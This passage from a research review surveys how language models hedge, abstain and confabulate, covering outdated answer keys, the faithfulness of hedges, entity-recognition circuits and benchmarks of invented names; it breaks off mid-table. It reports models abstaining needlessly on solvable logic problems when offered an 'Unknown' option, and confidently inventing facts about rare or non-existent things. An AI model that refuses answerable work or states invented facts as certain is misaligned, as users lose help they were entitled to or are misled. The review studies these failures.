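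An automatic grader is unlikely to detect that an answer key is out of date. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested language models as graders by giving them deliberately wrong reference answers. On stable facts, the graders often relied on what they had learned in training instead of the reference. They were more likely to accept the reference on fast-changing facts, possibly because their own knowledge of those facts was weaker. A grader that accepts a deliberately wrong reference would presumably accept an outdated one too.

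Other researchers remove questions whose answers can change. *Shared Doubt* (2026) used a language model to filter them out of a multilingual question set because the official answers might no longer be reliable. Its examples include who is prime minister of Japan and who runs Apple. Removing these questions protects the score, but the test then can't show how a model handles facts that change.

### Testing hedges without a current key

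A grader can score hedging without knowing who governs Ruritania today. To mark "Anna Sapt, as of my last update" as a justified hedge, the grader only needs to know that the office can change hands and that the model's training text ended some time ago. The label depends on the kind of question, so it stays valid much longer than the answer does.

*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) already provides such labels for 4,031 questions. It sorts them into twelve classes by how soon the answer is likely to change, from "within an hour" to "never". A Llama model classified each question 13 times, and the most common class became the label. For 1,121 questions, the right class depends on the circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change hourly during the Games but not between them.

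The labels contain errors. Six graduate students checked 240 questions, with three students on each. They matched the exact class 76% of the time and came within one class 81% of the time, so most disagreements were by more than one class. These errors matter for a test of hedging only if they move a question between the facts that need a hedge and the facts that don't.

Someone still has to draw that line. An office that changes hands every four years on average has roughly a one-in-five chance of doing so within a year of the training cutoff. A hedge seems reasonable there, but much less so for a fact that changes once a century. Piryani and colleagues' classes let an evaluator set the line by comparing the expected life of an answer with the age of the model's training text. The test then depends on knowing the cutoff, and the date a developer states may be later than the date when the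 model's knowledge of events ends.

Developers can use the same kind of label in training. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, reviewers of the training questions changed the target answer to "I don't know" when a question asked about current statistics, policies or statuses without a clear date. They could do this without looking up the current answers.

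Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, instead used answer keys to identify which facts had changed. They compared the 28 October and 18 December 2024 versions of FreshQA, chosen because the latest training cutoff among their models fell between them. A model should abstain if the answer changed between the two versions, and should answer if it didn't. Their broad definition of abstention includes caveats. The grader, another Llama model, agreed with human judgements on 88% of a sample of responses.

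This avoids guessing which facts are volatile, but it makes the right response depend on events the model can't know about. Saying "as of my last update" about Anna Sapt counts as a mistake if she keeps her office in a November election and as a success if she loses it. The versions are also only seven weeks apart. If a model's cutoff is much earlier, a fact that changed between that cutoff and October 2024 counts as one the model should know.

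Even so, the results show that the choice of scoring method matters for real models. On the FreshQA questions, more accurate models tended to abstain less often where they should have abstained. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

### Controls against blanket disclaimers

A test that contains only volatile questions would give full marks to Model C, and also to a model that learned to attach "this may have changed" to every sentence. To catch this, the test also needs stable questions that the model should answer without a hedge.

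These controls should resemble the volatile questions as closely as possible. A question about the chemical symbol for gold is a poor match for one about the prime minister of Ruritania, because a model might hedge on anything political and still commit to an answer on chemistry. "Who was the prime minister of Ruritania in 2015?" is a better control because it has the same form and concerns the same office, but its answer can't change. Sadi and colleagues similarly compared each question with an edited version of itself, so that differences in difficulty between questions couldn't explain the result.

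Suppose a test has 50 such pairs, and a model hedges on 48 of the volatile questions and 45 of the controls. Its justified hedge rate is 0.96 and its needless hedge rate is 0.90. The difference is only 0.06, so the model barely distinguishes the two kinds of question, although the first rate looks excellent by itself. Calling the hedges on controls needless assumes that the model knows the answers to all of them. If it never learned who governed in 2015, hedging is the right response, so the researcher should first ask each control question several times and drop those that the model can't answer.

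Kirichenko and colleagues use as controls the FreshQA questions whose answers stayed the same. These include volatile facts that happened not to change, where a hedge was good advice. The researchers measure recall, which is the justified hedge rate, and precision, the share of abstentions that were justified. They report that precision was generally high, so blanket disclaimers don't seem to have been common among their models. But precision depends on the mix of questions. Model C's precision is 40% in the example above and would rise to 90% if the model knew only 10 of the 100 answers, though its needless hedge rate would be 1 in both cases.

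Needless hedges can lead people to reject correct information. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often people accepted a model's contributions to a joint task. When the researchers hedged exactly the wrong contributions, acceptance of these fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed. They then placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which was right about 69% of the time. Acceptance of the correct contributions that were hedged this way fell from 87% to 49%. The differences with these imperfect hedges weren't statistically significant, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but a score that counts only justified hedges would leave it out.

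### Hedged answers that are right, stale or invented

So far every hedge has been an abstention. In practice, a model often hedges and also gives an answer, and then someone has to judge both. In the Ruritanian example, suppose the training text ended in 2024. Marek has since replaced Sapt, and Rassen never held the office.

| Answer to "Who is the prime minister of Ruritania?" | Scored with a current key | Scored by hedging |
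|---|---|---|
| "Josef Marek." | Right | No hedge |
| "Josef Marek, but please check." | Right | Justified hedge |
| "Anna Sapt." | Wrong | No hedge |
| "Anna Sapt, as of 2024." | Wrong | Justified hedge |
| "Viktor Rassen." | Wrong | No hedge |
| "Viktor Rassen, as of 2024." | Wrong | Justified hedge |
| "I can't tell you who holds the office now." | No answer | Justified hedge |

Scoring by correctness gives "Anna Sapt, as of 2024" no more credit than "Viktor Rassen", although the first is true and shows the reader what to check. If nobody has updated the answer key, it also marks "Anna Sapt" right and "Josef Marek" wrong. Scoring by hedging gives "Viktor Rassen, as of 2024" the same mark as "Anna Sapt, as of 2024", so a model could invent every name and still do well if it added a date. It also gives the name Sapt no more credit than a plain refusal, even though the name could help someone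 look up her successor.

Vu and colleagues combined the two in a limited way. In their strict mode, an answer that begins "As of my knowledge cutoff date" gets credit only if the fact clearly hasn't changed. The invented name therefore gets no credit, but neither does "Anna Sapt, as of 2024", because she has left office. Refusals also get no credit. In their 2023 tests, GPT-4 declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions and ChatGPT 16%, and GPT-4's greater caution earned it no credit in the accuracy scores.

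A fairer grader would check the answer against a dated history of the office, like the Wikidata lists that Elbadry and colleagues used to separate outdated answers from invented ones. The grader could then mark "Anna Sapt, as of 2024" as true and hedged, "Anna Sapt" as stale and unhedged, and both Rassen answers as confabulations. It could also catch a hedge with the wrong date, such as "Anna Sapt, as of 2026". Such a history takes less upkeep than an ordinary answer key because entries for past years stay correct and only the latest can expire. But "as of my last update" contains no date to check, so the grader still has to work out when the model's knowledge ends.

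## Whether a hedge reports the model's own confidence

If a model writes "It probably opened in 1911", a grader that scores hedging counts a hedge, whether or not the model had any doubt about the year. But a reader who trusts a confident answer assumes that the wording reflects the model's confidence. To test that assumption, researchers need a way to identify hedges in text and a separate estimate of the model's confidence.

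### How researchers read hedges

The simplest method is a program that searches each answer for listed words and phrases, such as "I think" or "might", and counts the answer as hedged if it finds one. This takes almost no computation, but the result depends on the list. If the list includes "may", the program can count "It opened in May 1911" as a hedge.

Another language model can instead find the hedges in short answers, with few errors. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) used a small Google model to pick out the phrase that expressed uncertainty in each sentence. When they checked 300 samples by hand, 97% of the phrases it had picked out were correct, and it had missed none.

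It is harder to measure how much doubt a phrase expresses. Researchers have mostly relied on a survey in which over 123 people gave probabilities for 18 phrases, such as "almost certain" and "about even". In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) built a much larger dataset. They had four models, including GPT-5, write answers to 200 short factual questions at five levels of confidence. One question was how old the pianist Ken Noda was when the Reagans invited him to perform at the White House. "I'm pretty sure Ken Noda was 20" expressed moderate confidence, and "It's possible he was 20 at the time" expressed low confidence. Five people rated the confidence of each of 10,000 such answers from 0 to 100, with 0 for a refusal to answer.

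Tao and colleagues then trained a small language model to predict the average rating. Its typical error (root mean square) was about 7 points. GPT-5's was about 14 points when they asked it for a rating directly, and about 17 with a prompt from earlier research. The small model rated the answers to a whole question set in 1.3 seconds, while GPT-5 took over ten minutes.

The 7-point figure is probably too favorable. The researchers kept only the ratings close to the average for their confidence level, about a quarter of the total, and then only the answers that still had at least three ratings. That left 1,622 of the 10,000 answers, so the test consists of phrases on which people largely agreed. It also has few examples from the ends of the scale, with 64 answers at high confidence and 11 at complete uncertainty. If one person takes "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% and another takes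 it to mean 70%, which Tao and colleagues acknowledge would be reasonable, the average of 50% is wrong for both.

### Disclaimers, side points and vague answers

Some hedges would be hard to interpret even with a perfect list of hedging phrases. Suppose a model answers, "The symbol for gold is Au. I can make mistakes, so please check important facts." A word list or a grader could count this as a hedge, but the second sentence isn't about gold. If we look at the model's other answers and find the same sentence after all of them, it can't reflect the model's confidence in any particular one.

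A hedge can also apply to the wrong part of an answer. If the question asks for the year, then in "The Zenda library opened in 1911, probably in the spring," the word "probably" covers only the season, and the year has no hedge. A grader can rate this answer correctly only if it sees the question and has instructions to ignore hedges on anything other than the answer to it. The small model from Tao and colleagues would have little basis for a rating, because the sentences in its training data were written to hedge the answer itself.

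A word list can also miss a hedge. If a model answers, "The library opened in the early twentieth century," the list would treat this as a committed answer because it contains no hedging phrase. But the answer hedges about the year, since it commits the model to much less than "1911" would.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, treat abstention as the extreme case of vagueness. They use the philosophical idea of a possible world, a complete way that things could be. A claim commits the speaker to the set of worlds in which it is true, and a vaguer claim is true in more worlds. An abstention rules out nothing, so it corresponds to the set of all possible worlds.

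To turn this into a method, they sample many answers from the model and count how many of them a claim covers. In the earlier example, a model gave 1911 nine times out of 20 and 1912 six times. Suppose three of the other five answers were years between 1905 and 1915.

| Answer about the Zenda library | Sampled answers it covers |
|---|---|
| "It opened in 1911." | 9 of 20 |
| "It opened in 1911 or 1912." | 15 of 20 |
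| "It opened between 1905 and 1915." | 18 of 20 |
| "I don't know when it opened." | 20 of 20 |

Jiang and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from a small Llama model. They started with the most common answer and added those closest in meaning, and GPT-4o then wrote a claim that covered this set and excluded the rest. A claim could cover most of the answers and still be false, because all 100 might be wrong. The researchers therefore used half of the questions, with known answers, to find what share of the sampled answers a claim had to cover to reach a given accuracy. On the other half, accuracy stayed within the range that this procedure guaranteed.

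Anyone can check whether a vague claim is true, while people disagree about what "likely" means. But someone who reads "between 1905 and 1915" doesn't learn that 1911 was the model's best guess, and can't tell whether the model was unsure or just brief. The Llama model's vagueness also didn't match its confidence by default. When the researchers simply asked it to be less specific, it often replaced names with "someone" or "something", and its claims didn't reach the accuracy the researchers had asked for. A version trained on their rewritten claims did better, though not always. It left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level of caution, and reduced one man's birthday from 8 May 1994 to "1994". But at a more cautious level, it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate".

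### Faithfulness

A hedge is faithful if it matches the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is true. If a model states without a hedge that a library opened in 1911, it is faithful if it is 99% confident in that year, even if the library opened in 1920. It is unfaithful if it is 30% confident, even if 1911 is right. Calibration, in contrast, depends on how often the answers are right.

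In 2024, Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva proposed a way to measure this, and several later studies build on it. As Liu and Cohan describe it, the measure compares how decisive an answer sounds to people with how consistently the model gives that answer when sampled again. Both run from 0 to 1, and the error is the absolute difference between them:

error = |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model's sampled answers agree with "1911" 45% of the time. "It opened in 1911" sounds fully decisive, so its error is |1 − 0.45| = 0.55. If people take "It possibly opened in 1911" to mean 40%, its error is only |0.40 − 0.45| = 0.05.

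Yona and colleagues found that models' hedges didn't match the consistency of their answers, whichever prompt the models received. Tao and colleagues object that a language model assigned the decisiveness scores, and that Yona's team checked those scores only against the 18 surveyed phrases. The 17-point error that Tao's team found for GPT-5 came from the same kind of prompt, so part of the apparent mismatch may come from misreading the hedges. Tao's team also reports that models hedge well when given a good prompt. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because Tao's team judged hedges by whether the answers were right, while Yona's team judged them by whether the answers were consistent.

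A hedge can also be useful without being faithful. If a model names Anna Sapt in every sample but writes "Anna Sapt, as of my last update", people may read the hedge as doubt about the name, even though the model's answers are consistent. The measure would then count a sensible warning as an error.

### Whether "perhaps" keeps one meaning

Yona and colleagues' measure assumes that a model uses hedges as people do. But a model could use them differently and still be consistent. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was about 80% confident, anyone who knew this could infer its confidence from the word, even though most people would take "perhaps" to mean lower confidence.

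Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets. They instructed each model to answer briefly and, when uncertain, to use at most one hedging phrase, or marker, per sentence. For each sentence, they sampled further answers to the same question and took the share that didn't contradict the sentence as the model's confidence in it. They defined a marker's meaning, for a given model and dataset, as the average confidence of the sentences that contain it. If a model writes "perhaps" in three sentences with confidences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then "perhaps" stands for 0.7. They left out markers that appeared fewer than ten times, and treated the absence of a hedge as a marker.

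Within a dataset, the markers' meanings were fairly stable. The average confidence behind a marker on some of the questions predicted the confidence behind it on the rest with an average error of 8 to 16 points, depending on the model. When the average came from a different dataset, the error was 12 to 29 points.

These errors matter because the markers differed little from one another. For each model, Liu and Cohan measured how much different markers varied within a dataset and how much the same marker varied across datasets, both as a fraction of the average. For GPT-5 these were 0.16 and 0.18. If its markers stood for 75% confidence on average, different markers would typically lie 12 points from that average, while a single marker would move by more than 13 points from one dataset to the next. In 12 of the 13 models, the same marker varied more across datasets than different markers did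 within one. For those models, a reader can therefore learn less about the model's confidence from whether it wrote "perhaps" or "likely" than from the kind of question it was answering.

The order of the markers seemed more reliable, largely because it included sentences without a hedge. The correlation between a model's rankings on different datasets was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models, where 1 means an identical order. When the researchers left out the sentences without a hedge, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Of the five models for which they highlight this comparison, only the small Qwen3-1.7B still had a stable ranking. For the others, the difference between hedging and not hedging was much more stable than any difference between hedges.

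Confident phrases also seem to be less informative than doubtful ones. Liu and Cohan found that mismatches between wording and confidence were concentrated among phrases with high average confidence. They suggest that models use these phrases automatically, while phrases with low average confidence more often reflect real doubt.

They also tried telling models that they had good access to their own uncertainty. In earlier research, this kind of prompt had made hedges match human usage better. Here, it brought the markers' meanings closer together in all four models tested. For a small Llama model, the spread within a dataset fell from 0.29 to 0.13. A prompt can thus make a model's hedges sound more appropriate to people while making it harder to tell the model's levels of confidence apart from the individual phrases.

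All of these results estimate the model's confidence from agreement among its sampled answers. This is reasonable, but the earlier measurements of hidden knowledge showed that a probe of the model's activations can rank answers differently from its output. A hedge could therefore look unfaithful by one estimate and faithful by the other.

### What the absence of a hedge means

Models often answer without hedging, so how we interpret unhedged answers matters a lot. In the Qwen results from *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), accuracy fell as the wording became less certain. The full table also covers a small Llama model, which hedged far more often.

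| Wording | Qwen: answers | Qwen: right | Llama: answers | Llama: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| No such wording | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

The order is the same for Llama, but only 29% of its answers had no such wording, compared with 67% of Qwen's. In both models, these answers were about as accurate as the model's average answer (about 62% for Qwen and 60% for Llama, calculated from the counts in the table). Readers of an unhedged answer from either model therefore learned almost nothing from its wording about whether to trust it.

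The table also doesn't show how well these models hedge unaided. They first wrote what they knew as short notes, in six runs. A small network, trained on examples labelled true or false, then gave each note a confidence, based partly on how many runs had produced it. Each note came with a phrase to match its confidence, such as "I believe", and the model was prompted to match its hedges to the notes. The order is therefore due in large part to the network.

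Even the network's phrases didn't express confidence alone, because its scores also depended on how useful a note was for answering the question. A note with a 50% chance of being true scored 0.67 if it was useful and 0.2 if it was peripheral. The model would then receive the phrase "I believe" in the first case and "I am not sure, but possibly" in the second.

In ordinary use, the model chooses its own hedges. Tao and colleagues compared the answers models gave with and without an instruction to hedge when uncertain. They used their small model to convert the wording to percentages, then compared these with whether the answers were correct. On difficult factual questions, the instruction raised the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, from 0.62 to 0.82 and cut its calibration error from 54 points to 20. For GPT-5, the AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53, and the calibration error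 stayed at 47 points.

An unhedged answer from Claude Sonnet 4 is therefore better evidence of confidence when the prompt asks for hedges. Without that instruction, the model may leave out a hedge just because nobody asked for one. The instruction made little difference to GPT-5, so a missing hedge was weak evidence of confidence with or without it. More thinking before the answer improved GPT-5's hedges in both cases.

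### Abstentions caused by the prompt

A prompt might also produce hedges that don't reflect real doubt. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, using logic problems in which the model has to say whether a conclusion is true or false given some premises. They then added "Unknown" as a third option, although every problem in this test had a definite answer.

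Across three models and two sets of problems, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. The accuracy of GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, fell from 61.9% to 23.2% on the harder set. The word itself hardly mattered, since replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would choose "'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty".

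The researchers then removed the extra option from the problems on which the models had abstained, and the models got about 66% of them right. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could solve these problems, but guessing between two options would give 50%. If the models guessed blindly whenever they didn't know the answer, then by the correction for guessing used earlier they knew only (0.66 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 32% of the answers, and about a third of the abstentions were needless.

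The abstentions were also somewhat informative. When the models could abstain, they answered about 65% of the problems and were right on roughly 91% of those. Their accuracy on the problems they declined was 66%, so they tended to abstain on the harder ones. They also chose "Unknown" far more often on separate problems whose premises didn't settle the conclusion.

Another possible explanation for part of the drop is that models treat "Unknown" as a claim about the problem, not about themselves. In logic, it can mean that neither the conclusion nor its opposite follows from the premises. A model that has found no proof can still pick the likelier of two options, but when "Unknown" is offered as a third, it may take the lack of a proof as a reason to choose it. Consistent with this, when the researchers asked the models whether they had abstained because of their own limits or because the problem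 was unanswerable, the models gave the second reason in at least 94.6% of cases. However, an automatic classifier judged that the models' written reasoning had already reached the right conclusion in 40.6% of the abstentions, so a different reading of "Unknown" is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

The effect hardly appeared in multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and general knowledge, where adding the "Unknown" option changed accuracy by at most 2.9 points. This is reassuring for tests of factual knowledge, although the models could answer most of those questions, so abstaining was rarely warranted. Multiple-choice logic questions are a better test. GPT-5.4-nano got only 50.6% right, or about 34% after correcting for guesses, yet it chose "Unknown" just 5.6% of the time. On the harder true-or-false set, its corrected score was about 24%, and it abstained on 69.4% of questions.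 The difference in corrected scores is far too small to explain the difference in abstention.

Ling and colleagues trace the habit mainly to instruction tuning, the training on example responses that teaches a model to follow requests. In those examples, a response that abstains because a question has no answer looks the same as one that abstains because the question is hard, so a model may learn to imitate both without distinguishing the reasons. In Google's Gemma 4 family, larger tuned models abstained less, so results from small models may overstate the problem in the largest ones.

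### When wording can be read as confidence

Developers and researchers can most reliably interpret a hedge by measuring what it means for one model on one kind of question. They can collect sentences where the model writes "probably", sample each question again, and record how often the answers agree. The average agreement rate will usually be a better guide than a general table of phrases. The kind of question and the prompt should stay the same, since changing either can shift both what a hedge means and how often the model uses one.

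Someone who reads a single answer can't do this. It makes sense for them to take "I'm not sure" more seriously than "I'm confident", and to assume a plain statement carries no information about confidence unless they asked for hedges and the model is known to respond to such requests. Small differences in wording, such as "likely" versus "perhaps", are usually not worth interpreting.

Training could make wording more informative by default. Tao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from Qwen3-8B, a small model, and sorted the questions into five levels by how much the answers agreed. They trained the model on sentences with hedges that matched these levels. Without any instruction to hedge, its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on a set of real search questions, and its calibration error fell from 44 points to 28. On the harder set that had supplied the training questions,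 the AUROC rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, and the calibration error fell only from 78 points to 76. Matching hedges to the agreement among answers can't correct a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer.

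## Whether hedging rises as facts become more obscure

Even if a model's wording matches its confidence, that confidence is useful only if it matches what the model learned. Obscure facts test this well because a model is less likely to know them. Ideally, it would hedge more as facts become more obscure, and always hedge when asked about a library that doesn't exist. In practice, models seem to abstain fairly often when a name is entirely new to them, but they often guess about real things that rarely appear in their training data.

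### Familiar names and missing details

One proposed explanation is that whether a model answers depends mostly on how familiar the name in the question is. It is associated with Anthropic's 2025 work on tracing the computations inside its models, and it has three steps:

1. The model declines by default when someone asks it for a fact.
2. If it recognises the name in the question, an internal signal suppresses this default and the model answers.
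3. If it recognises the name but never learned the requested detail, the default stays suppressed, and the model confidently invents something plausible.

Suppose someone asks a model what year Anna Sapt left school. Her name appears in thousands of newspaper articles in the training text, but hardly any of them mention her schooling. If the explanation is right, the model will probably give a year anyway, but would probably decline to answer the same question about "Anna Sappet", a name that appears nowhere in the text. It should hedge in both cases because it has learned neither year.

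### Turning recognition up and down

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a recognition signal in three small models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one Llama model. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

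They then examined the activations at the end of each name with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a few patterns from a very long list. Some patterns appeared almost only with known names and others almost only with unknown ones, across all four types of name. In the smaller Gemma model, the "known" pattern appeared for Michael Jordan and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the "unknown" pattern for "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

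To test whether these patterns affect the answers, the researchers asked the chat-tuned version of each model 100 questions about unknown names. Without any intervention, the smaller Gemma model declined some of them. It declined nearly all of them when the researchers added the "unknown" pattern to its activations, and far fewer when they removed that pattern from its parameters. Adding the "known" pattern reduced refusals only slightly, but made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

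The patterns also affected recall. Some parts of a model, called attention heads, copy information about a name to the place where the answer begins. These heads drew more on known names than on unknown ones, and adding the "unknown" pattern made them draw less even on known names.

These experiments are good evidence that recognising a name affects whether a model answers, but weaker evidence that declining is the default. If declining were the default, adding the "known" pattern should have reduced refusals a lot, because that pattern would switch the default off. The results fit at least as well with the idea that an unfamiliar name triggers a refusal. The added patterns were also about twice as large as the model's own activations, so signals of ordinary strength may have smaller effects.

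The experiments also don't directly test familiar names with missing details, because Ferrando and colleagues sorted whole names, not single facts. They came closer in a second experiment with an older Gemma model, using only questions that the model had tried to answer. One pattern, measured just before the answer began, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, so the model contained some information about its coming errors even on questions it went on to answer. The same pattern appeared in ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

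### Commitment first, doubt later

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why such information doesn't stop a model from answering. They used ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and both answerable and unanswerable questions. Some unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the information needed to answer them.

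Nguyen and colleagues took the scores that a model turns into probabilities for the first piece of its response, and defined a margin:

margin = highest score for a piece that begins an answer − highest score for a piece that begins an abstention

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. The margin also tended to be higher for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models could partly tell them apart. Even so, the margin was positive for more than a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

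A model processes text in a series of layers, each with many components. Nguyen and colleagues attached a dimmer to each component and trained the dimmers to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, to find which components mattered. In the typical model, about 5% of the components had a clear effect. Those that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that promoted abstaining. Even when a model correctly abstained, its margin moved towards answering for the first 80% of the layers before swinging back.

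The researchers then amplified each group of components by up to three times.

| Components amplified | Answered an unanswerable question | Abstained on an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Those promoting answers | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Those promoting abstention | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Amplifying the answer-promoting components tenfold nearly eliminated needless abstentions, but even when the abstention-promoting components were amplified a thousandfold, the models still answered many unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that early on, models build up a commitment to answering, and that the later push towards abstaining is often too weak to reverse it.

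The margin first moves towards an answer, which is hard to reconcile with declining as the default. If the answer-promoting components worked by suppressing a default refusal, removing them should have made the models decline more often. Instead, 31.7% of responses switched from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% switched the other way. However, the removal also lowered the AUROC by 0.17, so it may have damaged the models' ability to tell the two kinds of question apart.

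A model's activations also contained useful information that its responses did not reflect. A small classifier trained on the contributions of the selected components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did, and it cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%.

These results may not carry over to obscure facts. Nguyen and colleagues studied questions that nobody could answer from the information given, and they excluded wrong answers to answerable questions. The question about the Zenda library has an answer, but the model may never have learned it. A late and weak push towards abstaining would explain confident guesses about small-town libraries, but someone would have to repeat the experiment with rare facts to confirm this.

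### What a name alone predicts

In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained a probe called KEEN to predict what share of questions about a person, place or work a model would answer correctly. The probe's input was the model's activations at the end of the name, before the model had generated any text. The data covered 3,472 names, with about five questions each.

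On new names, the probe's scores correlated with the models' accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model. Views of the name's Wikipedia page correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32. Page views are therefore a rough guide to what a particular model knows about a particular name, even though models do better on popular names on average.

Gottesman and Geva also compared the probe's scores with hedging in two models, Vicuna 13B and Pythia 12B. The models hedged on a larger share of questions about names with lower scores. We'd expect this if models hedge more about names they have less knowledge of, and the researchers suggest that hedging may depend on the same features of the activations that the probe uses.

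But part of this relationship may come from how they graded answers. They counted a response as hedging if it contained any of twelve phrases, such as "I don't know" or "nobody knows", and as correct only if it contained the right name or value. A response that only hedged was therefore always graded as wrong. If a model hedged on every question about politicians, including those it could have answered, its measured accuracy on politicians would be low, and the probe would learn to give those questions low scores. The scores would then fall as hedging rose, even though many of the hedges were needless.

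The score also applies to a name as a whole. As Gottesman and Geva point out, it might predict that a model will be 55% accurate about Napoleon, but it can't show that the model doesn't know which military academy he attended. A model that hedged on half of the questions about Napoleon might have hedged on the half it knew, so the correlation doesn't show how often hedges on individual facts are justified.

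Another of their experiments shows how a name can remain familiar after recall fails. They trained a Llama 2 model further on articles about one subject at a time, which often reduced its accuracy on other subjects. From these other subjects, they selected 85 whose accuracy had fallen but whose probe score had not. Average accuracy on them fell from 50% to 24%, while the average score went from 0.46 to 0.49. Bypassing the model's later layers recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the model still contained the information. If the model's hedging depended on the same activations as the probe, the model would presumably have hedged no more often than before, despite getting about half as many answers right.

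### Things that don't exist

Testing models on facts about rare things is difficult, because someone has to find the right answers and the model may know some of them. Invented things avoid both problems, because there is nothing to know about them. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) therefore uses a set of 62,411 invented terms and names, and counts any response that doesn't abstain as a hallucination.

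They made new terms by blending parts of words and swapping the result into existing terms. For instance, "enteric" and "macromolecule" gave "entermolecule", which replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry". For names of events, works and places, they combined a common opening or ending with a rarer phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then searched a collection of over 2 trillion pieces of text and discarded any new term or name that appeared in it.

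Jung and Gonen tested 21 models, six of them on the full set. Among those six, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 92.7% of the questions, Qwen 2.5 7B on 90.9%, Mistral 7B on 66.1% and Gemma 3 12B on 26.7%. The two models that abstained most also tended to abstain more on questions about common, real things, so their high rates may partly reflect general caution.

The six models also gave information about invented things more often when asked what the thing meant (33.4% of responses) than when asked whether it existed (16.2%). Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, showed the same pattern on a smaller set of about 1,000 terms, with rates of 35.0% and 2.8%. A model may therefore deny that a term exists when asked directly, but define it when the question assumes it exists.

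Larger models weren't reliably more cautious. When asked where invented events, works and places were located, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 abstained 96.3% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter version 63.8%. Qwen 3 improved with size up to 14 billion parameters, but its abstention rate on the same questions fell from 83.9% at that size to 56.9% at 32 billion.

A response that abstains can still include false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 11 contained a false or invented claim about something related.

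Some of the hallucinations may be less serious than they sound, because some of the terms have an obvious meaning. Levamisole is a drug, so "levamisole dermatitis" would naturally mean skin inflammation that the drug causes. A model that explained the term this way without expressing doubt would be hallucinating by the paper's definition, though a doctor might give the same explanation.

### Rare things that do exist

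Jung and Gonen suggest that invented things can stand in for rare ones. To test this, they compared how often models abstained on invented things and on real things with at most 15 matches in their text collection. Across 64 combinations of eight models, four question types and two sets of items (terms and names), abstention rates on invented and rare things correlated at 0.755, compared with 0.322 for invented and common things, which had at least 500 matches. The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare things, for example by expressing uncertainty or asking for more context.

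In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found a difference between the two. Their benchmark consists mainly of long conversations, but a separate experiment uses 350 short questions. Of these, 200 ask about artworks and research papers, some invented and others real but obscure, using the same templates for both. One real artwork was "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar, and one invented artwork was "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte. The obscure papers had fewer than 50 citations.

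Models abstained more often on the invented items and tended to hallucinate on the obscure real ones. It is appropriate for them to abstain somewhat less on the real items, since they may know a few of those answers and can't know any of the invented ones. But knowing a few answers wouldn't cause more hallucinations, so the models must also have guessed more often on the real items when they didn't know the answer.

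Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training text, while an invented one leaves no consistent trace. The model then has a small chance of guessing right about the obscure item, and training can reward it for trying. This fits the recognition account well, since a faint trace might be enough to prompt an answer but not to make it correct. However, their experiment measured only responses, so it can't show whether the obscure names activated a recognition signal.

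### Whether the two findings conflict

Both papers' findings could be true of the same models. Jung and Gonen tested whether abstention rates on invented and rare things rise and fall together across models, while Fan and colleagues compared how high the rates are. Suppose three models abstain on 90%, 70% and 50% of questions about invented things, and on 60%, 40% and 20% of questions about rare ones. The two sets of rates are perfectly correlated, but each model's rate is 30 percentage points lower for rare things.

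It's less clear that real models keep the same ranking. The correlation of 0.755 doesn't establish this, because the 64 combinations differ in question type as well as model. In the following made-up example, two models answer two types of question.

| Model and question | Abstains on invented things | Abstains on rare things |
|---|---|---|
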